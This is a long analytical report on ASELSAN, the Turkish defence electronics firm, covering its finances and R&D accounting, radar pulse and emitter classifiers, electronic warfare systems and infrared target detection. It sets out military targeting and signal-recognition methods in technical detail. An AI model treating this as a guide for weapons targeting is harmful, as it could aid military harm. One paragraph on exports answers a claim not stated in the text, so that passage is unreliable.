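# ASELSAN's artificial intelligence and autonomy work in Turkish defence electronics

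## The company, its research spending and its AI units

ASELSAN is a defence electronics company based in Ankara. It makes radars, jammers, military radios, thermal cameras, command systems and the electronics of guided weapons, and sells railway signalling, traffic systems and medical equipment to civilian customers. Ali (2026), in *Türkiye's Aselsan marks half-century with record gains in 2025*, traces the company to 1975, when its job was to meet the communication needs of the Turkish Armed Forces. Its products use artificial intelligence mostly as a component, such as software that identifies which radar sent a pulse, finds a person in a thermal image or steers a vehicle.

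The Turkish Armed Forces Foundation (TSKGV) holds 74.2% of the shares, and the other 25.8% trade on the Istanbul stock exchange. ASELSAN's *Report of the Board of Directors* for 2024 describes a preferred class of shares whose holders elect or nominate six of the nine directors. The traded shares are too few to form a majority of that class, so the foundation controls the company. The board at that time included a deputy defence minister and a vice president of the Presidency of Defence Industries (SSB), the state agency that buys most of Turkey's major defence systems.

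SSB is also ASELSAN's largest customer. In *ASELSAN*, a report for the broker PhillipCapital, Öztürk and Bağcı (2026) put the agency's share of outstanding orders at 49.7% in mid-2026. Exports made up 14.7%, and Turkish Aerospace, the country's main aircraft maker, 13.2%. Buyer and seller are therefore close, so an SSB order is somewhat weaker evidence of a product's quality than an order won against foreign competitors.

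### Size and rank

ASELSAN's revenue in 2025 was TL 180.4 billion, up 15% from 2024 after inflation. Breaking Defense's *Turkey’s Aselsan sees over $4 billion in revenue* converted this to $4.11 billion. For the first nine months of 2026, Anadolu Ajansı's *ASELSAN'ın 9 aylık cirosu 151,5 milyar lira oldu* reports revenue of TL 151.5 billion, up 28%, and new orders of $14 billion. The backlog of signed but undelivered orders was $23.2 billion in June. It had reached $30.7 billion by the end of September, according to Haberler's *ASELSAN'ın hasılatı ilk 9 ayda reel yüzde 28 artarak 151,5 milyar TL'ye* (2026).

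About $9 billion of the new orders came in the third quarter. They include a €1.47 billion air defence contract that SSB signed in July. Öztürk and Bağcı connect the contract with Steel Dome, Turkey's layered air defence programme. The two analysts forecast in early September that the backlog would end the year at $26 billion, and it passed that level within weeks.

ASELSAN takes a long time to fulfil the orders in its backlog. According to the board report, a typical system project takes five to six years from start to delivery. Some systems that customers receive in 2026 therefore come from contracts signed in about 2020, and a new AI method may take years to reach a fielded product unless the company can add it as a software update.

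The company has more than 14,000 employees. Chief executive Ahmet Akyol says in Defence Industry Europe's *ASELSAN becoming global defence player and pillar of regional security architecture* that more than 10,000 of them are engineers.

ASELSAN is Turkey's largest defence contractor by arms revenue. The American trade publication Defense News ranked it 40th in the world in August 2026, up from 43rd, and Öztürk and Bağcı note that no Turkish company had entered the top 40 before. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) list published on 7 December 2026 ranks ASELSAN 45th, up from 48th, with arms revenue of $4.33 billion, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Five Turkish defense firms make SIPRI's global Top 100* reports. The five Turkish firms on that list had a combined $14.5 billion, of which ASELSAN accounts for about 30%.

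The Turkish firm closest behind ASELSAN on the SIPRI list is the ammunition maker ARCA, which entered at 56th, according to Haberler's *SIPRI listesinde 5 Türk savunma şirketinin toplam geliri 14,5 milyar dolara ulaştı* (2026). Hür Haber's *Baykar, ASELSAN ve ROKETSAN dev ülkeleri geride bıraktı* (2026) puts the drone maker Baykar 68th and the missile maker Roketsan 69th. The other Turkish firm on the list is Turkish Aerospace. It and Roketsan are rivals of ASELSAN but also buy its electronics, and ASELSAN owns a stake in Roketsan.

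Defense News puts ASELSAN's defence revenue at $4.5 billion, which is more than the company's total revenue of $4.11 billion, probably because the figures use different exchange rates. SIPRI puts arms at 95% of ASELSAN's revenue, which implies a total of about $4.56 billion, or 39.6 lira to the dollar. Breaking Defense used a rate of about 43.9, close to the market rate when the results came out in February 2026. The choice of rate changes ASELSAN's revenue in dollars by about a tenth. The later rate suits the accounts better because the lira fell during 2025 and the accounts express the whole year's revenue in lira of year-end purchasing power.

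The claim fails on exports. Baykar sells most of its drones abroad and reported $1.8 billion in exports for 2024. ASELSAN's deliveries abroad rose 89% to $958 million in 2025, according to TurDef's *ASELSAN profit rises sharply as backlog and exports expand*. That figure may slightly overstate its exports, because Öztürk and Bağcı put them at 15.3% of 2025 revenue, or roughly $650 million. Both figures can be right, because ASELSAN books much of its revenue as work on a contract proceeds, so the value of goods delivered in a year can differ from that year's revenue. New export contracts exceeded $2 billion. The home market still made up 83% of sales in the first half of 2026, according to Quwa's *Turkish Defence News*.

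ASELSAN's market value was $36.8 billion on 8 September 2026, almost nine times its 2025 revenue, and the company calls itself Turkey's most valuable. That valuation reflects what investors expect from the order book. It can't be used to rank ASELSAN against Baykar, which is family-owned and has no share price.

### What the research figure counts

ASELSAN says it spent $1.36 billion on research and development in 2025, 40% more than the year before. In a statement carried by Polygon Journal, it says $250 million of this was self-funded. The total is about 33% of its $4.11 billion revenue, and the self-funded part is about 6%. Defence Industry Europe gives a different figure, 7% of annual turnover, which would be about $290 million.

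The accounts contain a much smaller figure for research spending. Stock Analysis' *ASELSAN Elektronik Sanayi ve Ticaret Anonim Sirketi (IST:ASELS)*, a page on a financial data site, lists a research and development expense of TL 6.25 billion for 2025, or 3.5% of revenue. As a cross-check, the broker İş Yatırım gives total operating expenses of TL 15.6 billion, almost exactly the sum of this research expense and the selling and administrative costs on the data site. The stated $1.36 billion is close to TL 60 billion, nearly four times total operating expenses.

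| Measure for 2025 | Amount | Share of revenue | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated R&D, all funding | $1.36 billion | 33% | Polygon Journal |
| Self-funded part | $250 million | 6% | Polygon Journal |
| "7% of turnover" | about $290 million | 7% | Defence Industry Europe |
| R&D expense in the accounts | TL 6.25 billion (about $140 million) | 3.5% | Stock Analysis |

The large figure can still be correct, because the four rows count different things. Customers fund most of ASELSAN's development work. When SSB orders a radar that does not yet exist, the contract price covers both design and hardware. ASELSAN then records the design engineers' wages as a cost of sales against that contract's revenue, not as research expense. If the company's split is right, about $1.1 billion of the 2025 total, or 82%, came from customers.

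Research money can also bypass that line as development spending, which accounting rules require a company to record as an intangible asset once the product meets certain tests, including technical feasibility and a likely market. The cost then reaches the income statement in instalments over later years.

ASELSAN stated research spending of $804 million, or about TL 36 billion, for the first half of 2026. Its *Condensed Consolidated Interim Financial Statements and Independent Auditor’s Limited Review Report* (2026), which had a limited review and not a full audit, lists TL 3.05 billion in research expense and TL 19.5 billion in purchases of intangible assets. Some of those purchases may have been software licences or similar items, but if all of them were development, the two lines cover about TL 22.5 billion of the stated spending. The remaining TL 13 billion or so would then be in the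 cost of sales.

In the first half of 2025, ASELSAN bought intangible assets for TL 11.7 billion in mid-2026 lira, or about $260 million. That is already more than the $250 million it counted as self-funded research for the whole year. Either a good part of those assets is not research, or "self-funded" excludes some development that the company still treats as its own asset, perhaps because a customer or a grant helped pay for it.

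The $1.36 billion figure is a fair guide to how much engineering ASELSAN does in-house, and the board report ranks the company second in Turkey for research spending in 2023, down from first the year before. The 6% figure is a better guide to how much of its own money the company risks on new ideas. The 7% figure is probably a rounded or older version of the same share.

Spending has kept rising. Anadolu Ajansı gives $1.3 billion for the first nine months of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2025.

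ASELSAN has published no figure for how much of its research spending goes to AI. Its results break that spending down by who pays, not by technology. In its half-year statement, issued in August, ASELSAN (2026) lists the fields where investment has accelerated: low-orbit satellites, quantum computing, underwater systems, propulsion, microelectronics, lasers and long-range guided munitions. AI is absent from that list and from a similar one in October, though it does appear among the sources of revenue, as "AI-Powered Urban Security". The company may treat AI as part of its radars and cameras and budget for it there, in which case even ASELSAN might find it hard to produce a separate total.

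### Where the AI work sits

The organisation described in the board report for 2024 fits that reading, since it has no AI division. Five divisions design and build products:

- communication and information technologies
- microelectronics, guidance and electro-optics
- defence systems
- radar and electronic warfare
- transportation, security, energy, automation and health

Taha Yücel has led a separate vice presidency for technology and strategy since July 2022. The company also owns a software firm, BITES. An engineer who trains a program to recognise radar pulses may work in the radar division, a central research team or a university laboratory that the company supports.

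The ASELSAN Research Center is the central team most visible from outside, because company engineers list it as their affiliation on several machine-learning papers. Defence Industry Europe counts 11 ASELSAN research and development centres in Turkey, but this is a poor measure of the company's AI work. "R&D centre" is a legal status that the industry ministry grants to qualifying sites, with tax relief attached, and a centre for antennas or mechanical design counts the same as one for software.

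ASELSAN also pays for work at universities. ASELABS, its programme of joint laboratories, includes one for AI at Hacettepe University in Ankara, where the partners signed three projects in February 2026. Through the ASELSAN Academy, the company's engineers take postgraduate degrees with partner universities while keeping their jobs. This is useful for a defence company because a doctoral student already on its staff can work on problems, and perhaps on data, that an outside student could not see.

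Training large models takes computing power, and ASELSAN says in the statement carried by Polygon Journal that it has built one of Turkey's largest data centres on its own premises. The claim is hard to assess because the statement gives no power rating, number of processors or opening date. A defence company has good reason to keep such a facility in-house, since it could hardly send recordings of foreign radars to a commercial cloud.

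According to the same statement, AI in financial management, procurement, human resources and other processes saves $39 million a year. This would be about 1% of revenue, or 11% of operating expenses. A saving of that size is consistent with the accounts, which show that operating expenses rose 7% in 2025 while revenue rose 15%. But a growing company's overheads usually grow more slowly than its sales, with or without AI, and ASELSAN has not explained how it calculated the figure. In October 2026 Akyol again named AI as a reason for better margins, along with digital transformation and a richer product mix, but did not say how much each contributed.

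ASELSAN's largest investment in these years is in factories. It launched the Oğulbey Technology Base in 2025, and Breaking Defense reports a $1.5 billion investment in a Steel Dome facility that is evidently the same site. İş Yatırım says the full project will more than double the company's operating area. ASELSAN had planned to finish the first phase in the second quarter of 2026, and that phase began operating in the third. Oğulbey matters for AI only indirectly, because it will build the radars and air defence equipment that run the software.

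On 1 October 2026, at the TEKNOFEST technology festival in Şanlıurfa, Yücel nevertheless gave a reason for Turkey to concentrate on software. Yücel said that it is hard to compete in chips and displays because they require very large scale and heavy investment, while software offers more of an opening because Turkey has trained people and young programmers. Anadolu Ajansı's *ASELSAN Genel Müdür Yardımcısı Yücel'den yapay zeka, siber güvenlik, kod geliştirme* lists the fields Yücel had in mind as AI, cybersecurity, coding and quantum technologies. In the same interview, Yücel pointed to Ukraine, where cheap equipment has stopped expensive weapons.

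The argument works well for small, specialised AI. An engineer can train a network to recognise radar pulses on a single workstation, and a company that has built radars for decades already has the scarce inputs, which are good recordings and people who understand them. The argument works less well for large general-purpose models, which take thousands of advanced processors to train, so scale is a barrier there as Yücel sees it being in chips. Quantum technology also fits the argument poorly, since much of the difficulty is in the hardware. ASELSAN's own priorities partly conflict with the argument too, since both of its 2026 lists include microelectronics but not AI.

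### Classifiers, autonomy and kinds of evidence

Much of the AI that ASELSAN's engineers have described in print is a classifier, a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. The input might be a radar pulse, stored as a row of numbers, or an image, stored as a grid of numbers. The output is a probability for each category, such as 0.9 for "vehicle" and 0.1 for "person". Engineers train the program on examples with known labels instead of writing the rules by hand. Each prediction receives a penalty, commonly −ln p, where p is the probability the program assigned to the correct label. The penalty is about 0.05 for a confident right answer (p = 0.95) and 3.0 for a confident wrong one (p = 0.05). The training procedure then makes small changes to the program's internal numbers, often millions of them, to lower the average penalty, and repeats this many thousands of times.

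After training, the engineers test the classifier on new examples. The accuracy they report applies to inputs like those in the test. A classifier trained on summer images may do badly in snow, and one trained on twelve types of radar signal will label a thirteenth type as one of the twelve unless its designers include an "unknown" answer.

Automation means that a machine carries out steps that people fixed in advance. Autonomy here means that a machine can carry out a function, such as steering or choosing a target, without a human command at each step, usually in conditions that nobody could plan for in advance. The distinction is not sharp, and companies prefer "autonomy" because it sounds more impressive. In its August statement, ASELSAN calls a driverless metro line with its signalling "fully autonomous", though a train on a closed track with set stops is closer to automation.

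It also makes little sense to call a whole vehicle autonomous or not, because it may steer itself while a soldier controls the gun. For weapons, the usual question is what role a person has in the decision to act. A machine with a human in the loop waits for someone to approve the action, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a supervisor stops it. In a fast engagement, the supervisor may have only seconds to do so.

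The public evidence about such systems consists of published experiments, company claims, and records of contracts and deliveries. Published experiments are the most informative about method because the engineers describe their data and report error rates, but a network that works in a paper may never have gone into a product. Company claims, such as the $39 million saving, cover far more products but usually omit the test conditions an outsider would need to check them. Contracts and deliveries prove that a customer committed money or received equipment, but they rarely show what the software does. In December 2025, for example, ASELSAN signed a $410 million contract to supply Poland with electronic warfare systems, as Breaking Defense reported, but the sale doesn't show whether a trained classifier or hand-written rules identify the radars.

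## Recognising radar signals and targets

ASELSAN's work on radar and electronic warfare (detecting, jamming and deceiving an opponent's radars and radios) involves two recognition problems. One is identifying foreign radars, as the systems sold to Poland have to do. The other is identifying whatever reflected a radar's own pulse.

The delay between a radar's pulse and its echo gives the distance to an object, and the echo's shift in frequency gives the object's speed towards or away from the radar. Neither number shows whether the object is a fighter, an airliner or a flock of birds, so the software needs finer detail. A pulse with a wide bandwidth separates the reflections from an aircraft's nose, wings and tail, which gives a rough profile of its shape. Rotor and engine blades add their own small frequency shifts, and a radar flying past a target can combine many echoes into an image.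 *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2022 network that recognised aircraft such as the Yak-42 and An-26 from their profiles with at least 92% accuracy.

The software in an electronic warfare receiver must identify the type of radar from its pulses alone, without an echo to analyse. The type matters because a ship's navigation radar and a missile battery's guidance radar call for very different reactions. The software can sometimes identify the individual radar as well. In an example from *Specific Emitter identification for Radar Signals*, an entry in the online reference EMSOPEDIA, the pulses match the Furuno DRS12A, a radar type found on Floréal-class frigates. Measurements of about 200 characteristics then narrow the match to serial number 00823, which belongs to the frigate Vendémiaire.

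Recognising radar signals and recognising targets both have large literatures. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Learning Applied to Radar Signal Processing* (Lang, Fu and colleagues, 2020) draws on more than 600 papers and has separate chapters on identifying radars and interpreting radar images.

A radar's intra-pulse modulation, the pattern of frequency or phase changes inside a single pulse, helps identify its type. A long pulse carries more energy and so reaches further, but it blurs together objects that are close to each other. Radar designers avoid this by varying the frequency or phase during the pulse, so the radar can compress the echo into a short spike. Some radars sweep steadily through a band of frequencies, some hop between frequencies, and others change phase suddenly according to a code.

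### A pulse classifier from 2018

In September 2018, three engineers from ASELSAN's radar and electronic warfare division and Orhan Arikan of Bilkent University in Ankara presented a classifier for modulation patterns within radar pulses at a conference in Rome. Their classifier, described in *Classification of intra-pulse modulation of radar signals* (Akyon, Alp and colleagues, 2018), combined two small convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which find local patterns by passing small filters over their input.

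The method starts once another part of the receiver has detected a pulse. The paper models the pulse as x(t) = a(t)·e^(jφ(t)) + z(t), where a(t) is its strength, φ(t) its phase (the position in the wave's cycle) and z(t) the noise. Frequency is the rate at which phase changes, so a frequency sweep makes φ(t) curve smoothly, while a phase code makes it jump.

The software first turns a radar pulse into an image, with time on one axis, frequency on the other, and brightness showing power. To do this, it measures which frequencies are present in one short stretch of signal at a time. This leaves the image blurred, so the software sharpens the lines by moving each patch of energy to the centre of the energy around it. It then shrinks the image to 128 by 256 pixels. A frequency sweep appears as a sloping line, and frequency hops as separate dashes.

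Phase codes are much harder to see, because the image keeps the power at each frequency and discards the phase. In QPSK, 8-PSK and 16-PSK, the phase takes 4, 8 or 16 evenly spaced values, so the smallest jumps are 90, 45 and 22.5 degrees. All three stay on one carrier frequency and look like nearly the same horizontal band.

For this reason the software also lists phase jumps. It slides a short curve, proportional to t·e^(−πt²/σ²), along the phase. In effect this subtracts the phase just before each moment from the phase just after it, with some smoothing to limit noise. A jump produces a sharp peak, which a statistical fit identifies as an outlier. The software then rounds the size of each jump to one of a set of levels and adds it to the list.

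One CNN takes the image as input and the other takes the list. Each has three layers, with 8, 4 and 2 filters. The engineers reduced the number of filters from layer to layer, whereas most designs increase it, so that the network would have fewer parameters to learn from a limited set of examples. Each CNN outputs five numbers, and two final layers combine the ten into a probability for every modulation type. The engineers trained both CNNs and the final layers together, so training could give more weight to whichever input was more reliable.

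The smaller of Akyon and colleagues' two tests used seven modulation types at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 10 decibels, meaning the signal was ten times as strong as the noise. They say this is about the lowest SNR at which an electronic warfare receiver can typically detect a pulse in real time. With 100 training pulses per type, their classifier was right 98.65% of the time. A CNN given only an image reached 75.57%, and a method that compares a pulse with delayed copies of itself reached 67.10%. With 900 training pulses per type, the figures were 100%, 88.62% and 67.79%.

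The choice of signal types explains much of the gap. The team took its test set from the paper that introduced the image-only CNN and added QPSK, 8-PSK and 16-PSK. A classifier that recognised the other four types perfectly and guessed at random among these three would score 71%, close to the image-only CNN's score with 100 pulses. The test is therefore good evidence that the list of jumps helps with phase codes, but weaker evidence of a general advantage.

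The larger test had 23 types, with 900 training pulses and 500 test pulses for each. Accuracy was 98.10% at an SNR of 5 dB and 99.83% at 10 dB. When the engineers combined the predictions for ten pulses of the same type, accuracy rose to 99.85% at 5 dB and 100% at 10 dB.

Classifying one pulse took about 42 milliseconds on an ordinary desktop computer of the time, with an Intel i5 processor and an Nvidia GTX 970 graphics card. A radar that sends 1,000 pulses a second emits 42 in that time, and a receiver may pick up many radars at once. The engineers still considered the method fast enough for live use. This is plausible if the receiver first groups the pulses by radar and classifies only a few from each group, since a radar often repeats the same pattern. Preparing the two inputs took 39 of the 42 milliseconds, so faster signal processing would have saved far more time than a smaller network.

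The main limitation is the data, nearly all of which were synthetic pulses with random noise and no overlapping signals. The engineers added field recordings to the test set for only some of the types, and did not report accuracy on the recordings separately. The results therefore don't show how much accuracy falls on real pulses rather than simulated ones. The classifier also had no "unknown" category for patterns outside its list.

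Most research in the field assumes that the pulse has already been detected, so Akyon (2020), in the Bilkent master's thesis *Deep learning in electronic warfare systems*, added a network that detects pulses and classifies them in one step. The thesis also describes a simulator that generates more than 15 kinds of modulation with realistic noise. The results reported in the thesis come from simulation.

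### Telling one radar set from another

The same group's work on identifying individual radar sets made more use of real signals. Two sets of the same model send slightly different pulses because their components are not identical, but noise easily hides the differences. Gök, Alp and Arıkan (2020), in *A new method for specific emitter identification*, lined up many pulses from one radar and added them. The pulses reinforce each other while the noise partly cancels out, and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) rose by more than 25 dB, or a factor of over 300. Since adding n identical pulses improves the SNR by at most a factor of n, this takes more than 300 pulses, about a third of a second of signal from a radar that sends 1,000 a second.

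The method then splits the strength and frequency of the combined pulse into simpler components and calculates features from each. Gök and colleagues reported "highly successful" identification on real radar datasets. *Specific Emitter Identification Based on Joint Variational Mode Decomposition* (2024) criticises earlier work that used this kind of splitting for generally ignoring noise. That criticism seems to apply poorly to this method, since much of it is devoted to removing noise.

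The path between the radar and the receiver is a bigger worry. *Cross-channel Specific Emitter Identification and Verification via Signal Envelope* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) found that radio transmitters are harder to identify when the balance between direct and reflected signals changes. Reflections alter a signal's strength over time, which is one of the two things Gök and colleagues measured. Adding pulses together removes random noise but not a distortion that all the pulses share. A fingerprint recorded at sea may therefore match less well when the same ship is near a mountainous coast.

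### The state of the problem in 2026

The ASELSAN classifier is now eight years old, and accuracies above 90% are common in papers on intra-pulse modulation. These results are hard to compare because most teams test on private data, with different modulation types and noise levels. *AIMC-Spec* (Cocks, Dreo and colleagues, 2026) presents a public dataset built to fix this. It contains 30 types of simulated pulse, half frequency-modulated and half phase-modulated, with 100,000 training pulses and 1,000 test pulses for each. The team rebuilt five published models, trained them on the same data and tested them at five SNR levels from −6 to +6 dB.

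| Model | Accuracy in earlier work | AIMC-Spec average, all 30 types | AIMC-Spec average, 15 frequency-modulated types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LDC-Unet | 91.17% (12 types, −10 dB) | 66.91% | 87.95% |
| ViT | 92.7% (6 types, −16 dB) | 61.19% | 84.07% |
| LPI-Net | 98.6% (13 types, 0 dB) | 59.72% | 83.05% |
| CDAE-DCNN | over 95% (12 types, −9 dB) | 53.39% | 78.95% |
| STFT-CNN | 96.7% (6 types, −6 dB) | 32.62% | 65.80% |

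Every model did far worse than in its original paper, even though most of the original tests had more noise. The larger number of types explains part of the drop. The benchmark's design may explain another part, because Cocks and colleagues replaced each model's own method of making images with a common one. This makes the comparison between networks fairer, but may remove something a particular model relied on.

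Phase codes are the main difficulty. If LDC-Unet recognised the frequency-modulated types about as well in the full test as in the separate one, it must have averaged about 46% on the phase-modulated types. Giving a network phase information does not solve the problem by itself, since the ViT model takes phase instead of power as input and still came second.

Huang and colleagues describe the same weakness in their July 2026 survey. One system from 2024 mistook about 27% of pulses using the P1 code for pulses using the P4 code. Both codes use small phase steps to imitate a frequency sweep, so their images are very similar. The survey also describes radar recognition data as largely proprietary, with few measured signals.

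Cocks and colleagues cite the ASELSAN paper but did not test its classifier. Its 98.10% at 5 dB is much higher than LDC-Unet's 74.29% at 6 dB, but the two scores come from different data. AIMC-Spec has seven more signal types and includes pulses as short as 0.5 microseconds, while the ASELSAN pulses lasted at least 2 microseconds, giving the classifier more signal to work with. Someone would have to run the 2018 design on the public AIMC-Spec data to find out how much of its lead would remain.

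### AI in the fighter radar

Akyon and colleagues do not name any product that uses their classifier. ASELSAN's most specific AI claim in this field is about a nose radar for fighter aircraft and concerns the other recognition problem, identifying targets from their echoes. The radar first flew on a Turkish F-16 on 15 February 2024. It steers its beam electronically through an array of small transmitters, so it can switch quickly between searching, tracking and mapping the ground.

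Yaylali (2024), writing for the defence publisher Janes, lists automatic target classification with AI-supported algorithms among the functions of ASELSAN's AESA radar for the F-16. Breaking Defense's *Following AESA radar first flight on F-16, Aselsan eyes 5th-gen aircraft integration* (2024) lists "automatic target limitation" instead. This is probably a translation error, since the Turkish words for classification (*sınıflandırma*) and limitation (*sınırlandırma*) differ by one letter.

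The claim describes a function without specifying the target categories. These could be fighter, helicopter and drone, or they could be vehicles in a radar image of the ground, which is a different problem with different data. Yaylali notes that the company did not disclose technical specifications. The papers on radar pulses can't clarify the categories because they deal with signals from other radars, not echoes.

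The same radar can monitor other radars' signals and jam in a chosen direction, so it does some of the work of an aircraft's electronic warfare suite. In its list of the radar's functions, ASELSAN mentions AI only for target classification. A trained classifier may also sort the signals the aircraft picks up, but the company has not claimed this for the radar.

Later flights have provided more information about range than about target recognition. ASDNews' *ASELSAN's MURAD 100-A AESA Fire Control Radar Completes 1st Flight* (2025) reports that the MURAD 100-A radar flew on Baykar's Akıncı drone in February 2025 and later on its unmanned jet, Kızılelma. From images of the Kızılelma installation, TURDEF's *ASELSAN’s MURAD 100-A Radar Completes First KIZILELMA Flight* inferred a maximum search range of about 160 nautical miles and simultaneous tracking of up to 12 targets. A radar can track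 targets without identifying them, and there appear to be no public accuracy figures or independent tests of the MURAD 100-A's target classification.

### KORAL, ILGAR and MİLKED

KORAL is a family of truck-mounted systems that detect and jam radars. ASELSAN launched the KORAL AD version in Istanbul in May 2026. It detects, identifies and classifies hostile radars, according to the company statement in Joint Forces News' *New ASELSAN EW and C-UAS Capabilities at SAHA* (2026). The 2018 classifier would help with this task, but the statement mentions AI only for GÖKALP, an interceptor drone launched on the same day. TRT World's *Türkiye targets global defence market with high-tech electronic warfare arsenal* (2026) also mentions AI only for GÖKALP.

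Descriptions of KORAL-2, which SSB has ordered in series, are similar. SSB's project page describes a system with redesigned subsystems that weakens an enemy's ability to detect and track aircraft. DefenseMirror's *Turkish Army to Receive Two New Ground-based Electronic Warfare Systems This Year* (2026) describes a crew of two operators and a supervisor, with one operator responsible for detection, signal analysis and direction finding. Software almost certainly does much of the sorting before the operator sees a result, but it could use a trained network, hand-written rules or a library of known radars. ASELSAN has also upgraded the older KORAL 100. Defence Industry Europe's *Aselsan completes modernisation of KORAL 100 electronic warfare system* lists wider frequency coverage, more power and better beam steering, which are mostly hardware changes.

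Promotional material is vaguer. Defense One's *Commanding the Electromagnetic Domain* (2025), a sponsored article about KORAL 200 and the anti-drone weapon EJDERHA, ends by offering command-and-control systems "powered by artificial intelligence" without specifying what the AI does. Shephard Media's *Dominating the spectrum* (2026) refers to systems that share information and support decision-making, which could mean either a shared map or a trained model.

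ILGAR jams radio communications rather than radars. Its main claimed capability is reactive jamming, which means finding a radio's new frequency each time it hops and jamming it there. If a radio hops 100 times a second, the jammer has less than 10 milliseconds for each hop. Speed therefore matters more than fine recognition, and a simple detector of new energy in the band may be enough. DefenseMirror reported that the Turkish forces would receive ILGAR-2 and KORAL-2 in 2026.

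MİLKED is a land-based system that listens for and analyses signals. *Aselsan highlights field-proven air defence, electronic warfare and command systems* (Chomsky, 2026) reports that the Turkish Armed Forces used it at the EFES 2026 exercise, along with more than 30 other ASELSAN systems. The article doesn't say that MİLKED uses AI, and it gives no results from the exercise. ASELSAN says the exercise demonstrated its equipment's reliability, but the public can't tell how many signals MİLKED identified correctly.

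Ahmet Alemdar, a co-founder of the Turkish publication Defense Türk, told Daily Sabah that AI-backed electronic warfare systems would play a more active role in the future and that Turkey was focusing on their research and development. That would explain why the product descriptions contain so little about AI, but secrecy might too. An opponent who knew which modulation types a receiver confuses could program its radars to use them, so ASELSAN and its customers have good reason not to publish error rates even if they have measured them.

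## Cameras, border surveillance and city policing

When a radar echo is ambiguous, an operator can often identify the object by looking at a camera image. ASELSAN sells electro-optics (cameras, infrared sensors and lasers) for aircraft, ships, border posts and city streets. The camera software detects an object by finding a patch of the image that stands out from its surroundings or has moved since the last frame. A classifier then labels the object, and a tracker follows it.

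A simple tracker predicts where the object will be in the next frame, then moves that prediction part of the way towards the measured position. If it predicts a truck at pixel 500, measures it at 510 and uses a correction factor of 0.4, its new estimate is 504. A small factor smooths out noise but makes the tracker lag when the truck turns. While trees hide the truck, the tracker can only keep predicting, and the classifier helps confirm that the vehicle that emerges is the same one.

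The range at which this works depends largely on how many pixels cover the target. If a camera spreads a 2-degree-wide view over 1,280 pixels, each pixel covers about 27 centimetres at 10 kilometres, so a truck 2.5 metres high is nine pixels tall and a person is about two pixels wide. An old rule of thumb from US Army night-vision research is that an observer needs about two pixels across an object's smaller dimension to notice it, eight to recognise its type and 13 to identify it. By this rule, the operator could tell that the truck is a truck but would see the person only as a spot. A trained network may do somewhat better, but it can't recover detail that the camera didn't record.

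Thermal infrared cameras record heat, so they work in darkness. Objects at everyday temperatures radiate most strongly at wavelengths near 10 micrometres, about 20 times that of green light. Hot engine exhaust peaks nearer 4 micrometres. Thick fog weakens the signal, and a person can be hard to see when the ground is as warm as their skin and clothing. Ordinary glass blocks most thermal infrared, and the letters on a number plate are about as warm as the plate, so police cameras that read plates or faces use visible or near-infrared light.

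### ASELFLIR, TOYGUN and KARAT

ASELFLIR is a family of stabilised turrets that hang under a helicopter or drone. Each turret combines day and thermal cameras with a laser that measures distance and, on the targeting versions, marks a target for a guided weapon. TOYGUN serves a similar purpose on jets, but sits inside the airframe behind a flat-sided window to add less to the aircraft's radar reflection. KARAT is an infrared search and track system, which scans the sky for the heat of other aircraft. It transmits nothing, so it doesn't reveal its position, but a single heat sensor measures direction much better than distance.

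None of these jobs requires a neural network. Engineers built automatic trackers and infrared search systems decades before deep learning, so "automatic target tracking" in a brochure is weak evidence of AI. A claim that a system classifies targets by type is stronger evidence, especially if it comes with a list of the types.

Canada's export bans sped up the use of ASELSAN's drone cameras, but the company was already developing them. Baykar's TB2 drone carried a Canadian-made camera, the Wescam MX-15D, until Canada suspended exports in October 2020 over the drone's use in the war in Nagorno-Karabakh. In early November, Baykar fired a guided munition from a TB2 using CATS, an ASELSAN targeting camera, which could not have been designed in the month since the suspension. Canada had also frozen exports to Turkey in 2019, which may have added urgency, but ASELSAN had been building airborne thermal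 cameras for years by then. The bans probably mainly affected demand, by giving Baykar a strong reason to buy the ASELFLIR-500, the successor to CATS.

### Finding a target a few pixels wide

A distant aircraft may cover only a few pixels of an infrared image, or less than one. In *Filter Design for Small Target Detection on Infrared Imagery Using Normalized-Cross-Correlation Layer*, Demir and Akagündüz (2020) trained filters to detect such small targets. H. Seçkin Demir worked in ASELSAN's electro-optics design department, and Erdem Akagündüz worked at Çankaya University in Ankara.

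Their network compares each patch of 15 by 15 pixels with a set of small templates. For a patch p and a template f with n pixels each, the score is

1/(n − 1) · Σ (pᵢ − μₚ)(fᵢ − μ_f) / (σₚσ_f)

where μ is the average brightness and σ the standard deviation, a measure of contrast. The score runs from −1 to 1. An ordinary CNN multiplies the raw pixel values by the filter, so a warmer day can change its output. Here, adding 100 to every pixel changes nothing, and neither does doubling the contrast. The network therefore can't learn to rely on the air temperature in its training images, which is a real danger when those images are few. The price is that a nearly empty patch of sky gets its faint noise scaled up along with everything else.

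Training sets the shape of the templates, which engineers used to choose by hand. A small decision layer then combines the scores. Once the network is trained, engineers can use the templates on their own. Demir and Akagündüz also designed a version for FPGAs, reconfigurable chips common in military cameras. This version avoids slow square roots by replacing the standard deviation with the average distance from the mean. They expected the change to reduce accuracy slightly.

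The data came from 4,843 frames of seven scenes. Five showed real drones, helicopters and planes against terrain, sea and cloud, and two showed artificial points of light in a laboratory. The laboratory scenes helped because a faulty detector pixel can look just like a distant aircraft. From these frames, the two researchers cut 5,047 patches with a target and more than two million without one. They reduced the patches without targets to 123,385 varied examples, and rotated and shifted the patches with targets to produce about 64 times as many.

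Demir and Akagündüz report that the trained filters gave a better trade-off between detections and false alarms than hand-chosen ones. Outsiders can't repeat the test, because the images and the details of the optics belong to a classified ASELSAN project. Seven scenes are also a small sample, and shifted copies of a patch add no new weather or terrain. Still, this work is more closely tied to a real product than the radar pulse research, which used mostly synthetic signals.

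### MARVEL and the recognition of ships

Researchers at the ASELSAN Research Center assembled MARVEL, a collection of 2 million ship photographs from Shipspotting, a website for hobby photographers. In *Generic and attribute-specific deep representations for maritime vessels*, Solmaz, Gundogdu and colleagues (2017) used it to recognise a ship's type and identity and to estimate features such as its length from a single picture.

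The photographers had already supplied the labels. About 1.6 million images were labelled with one of 197 ship types, and about as many with one of 103,701 IMO numbers. An IMO number stays with a ship when its name, flag or owner changes, so the team could also use photographs with the same number to fill in missing labels and correct inconsistent ones.

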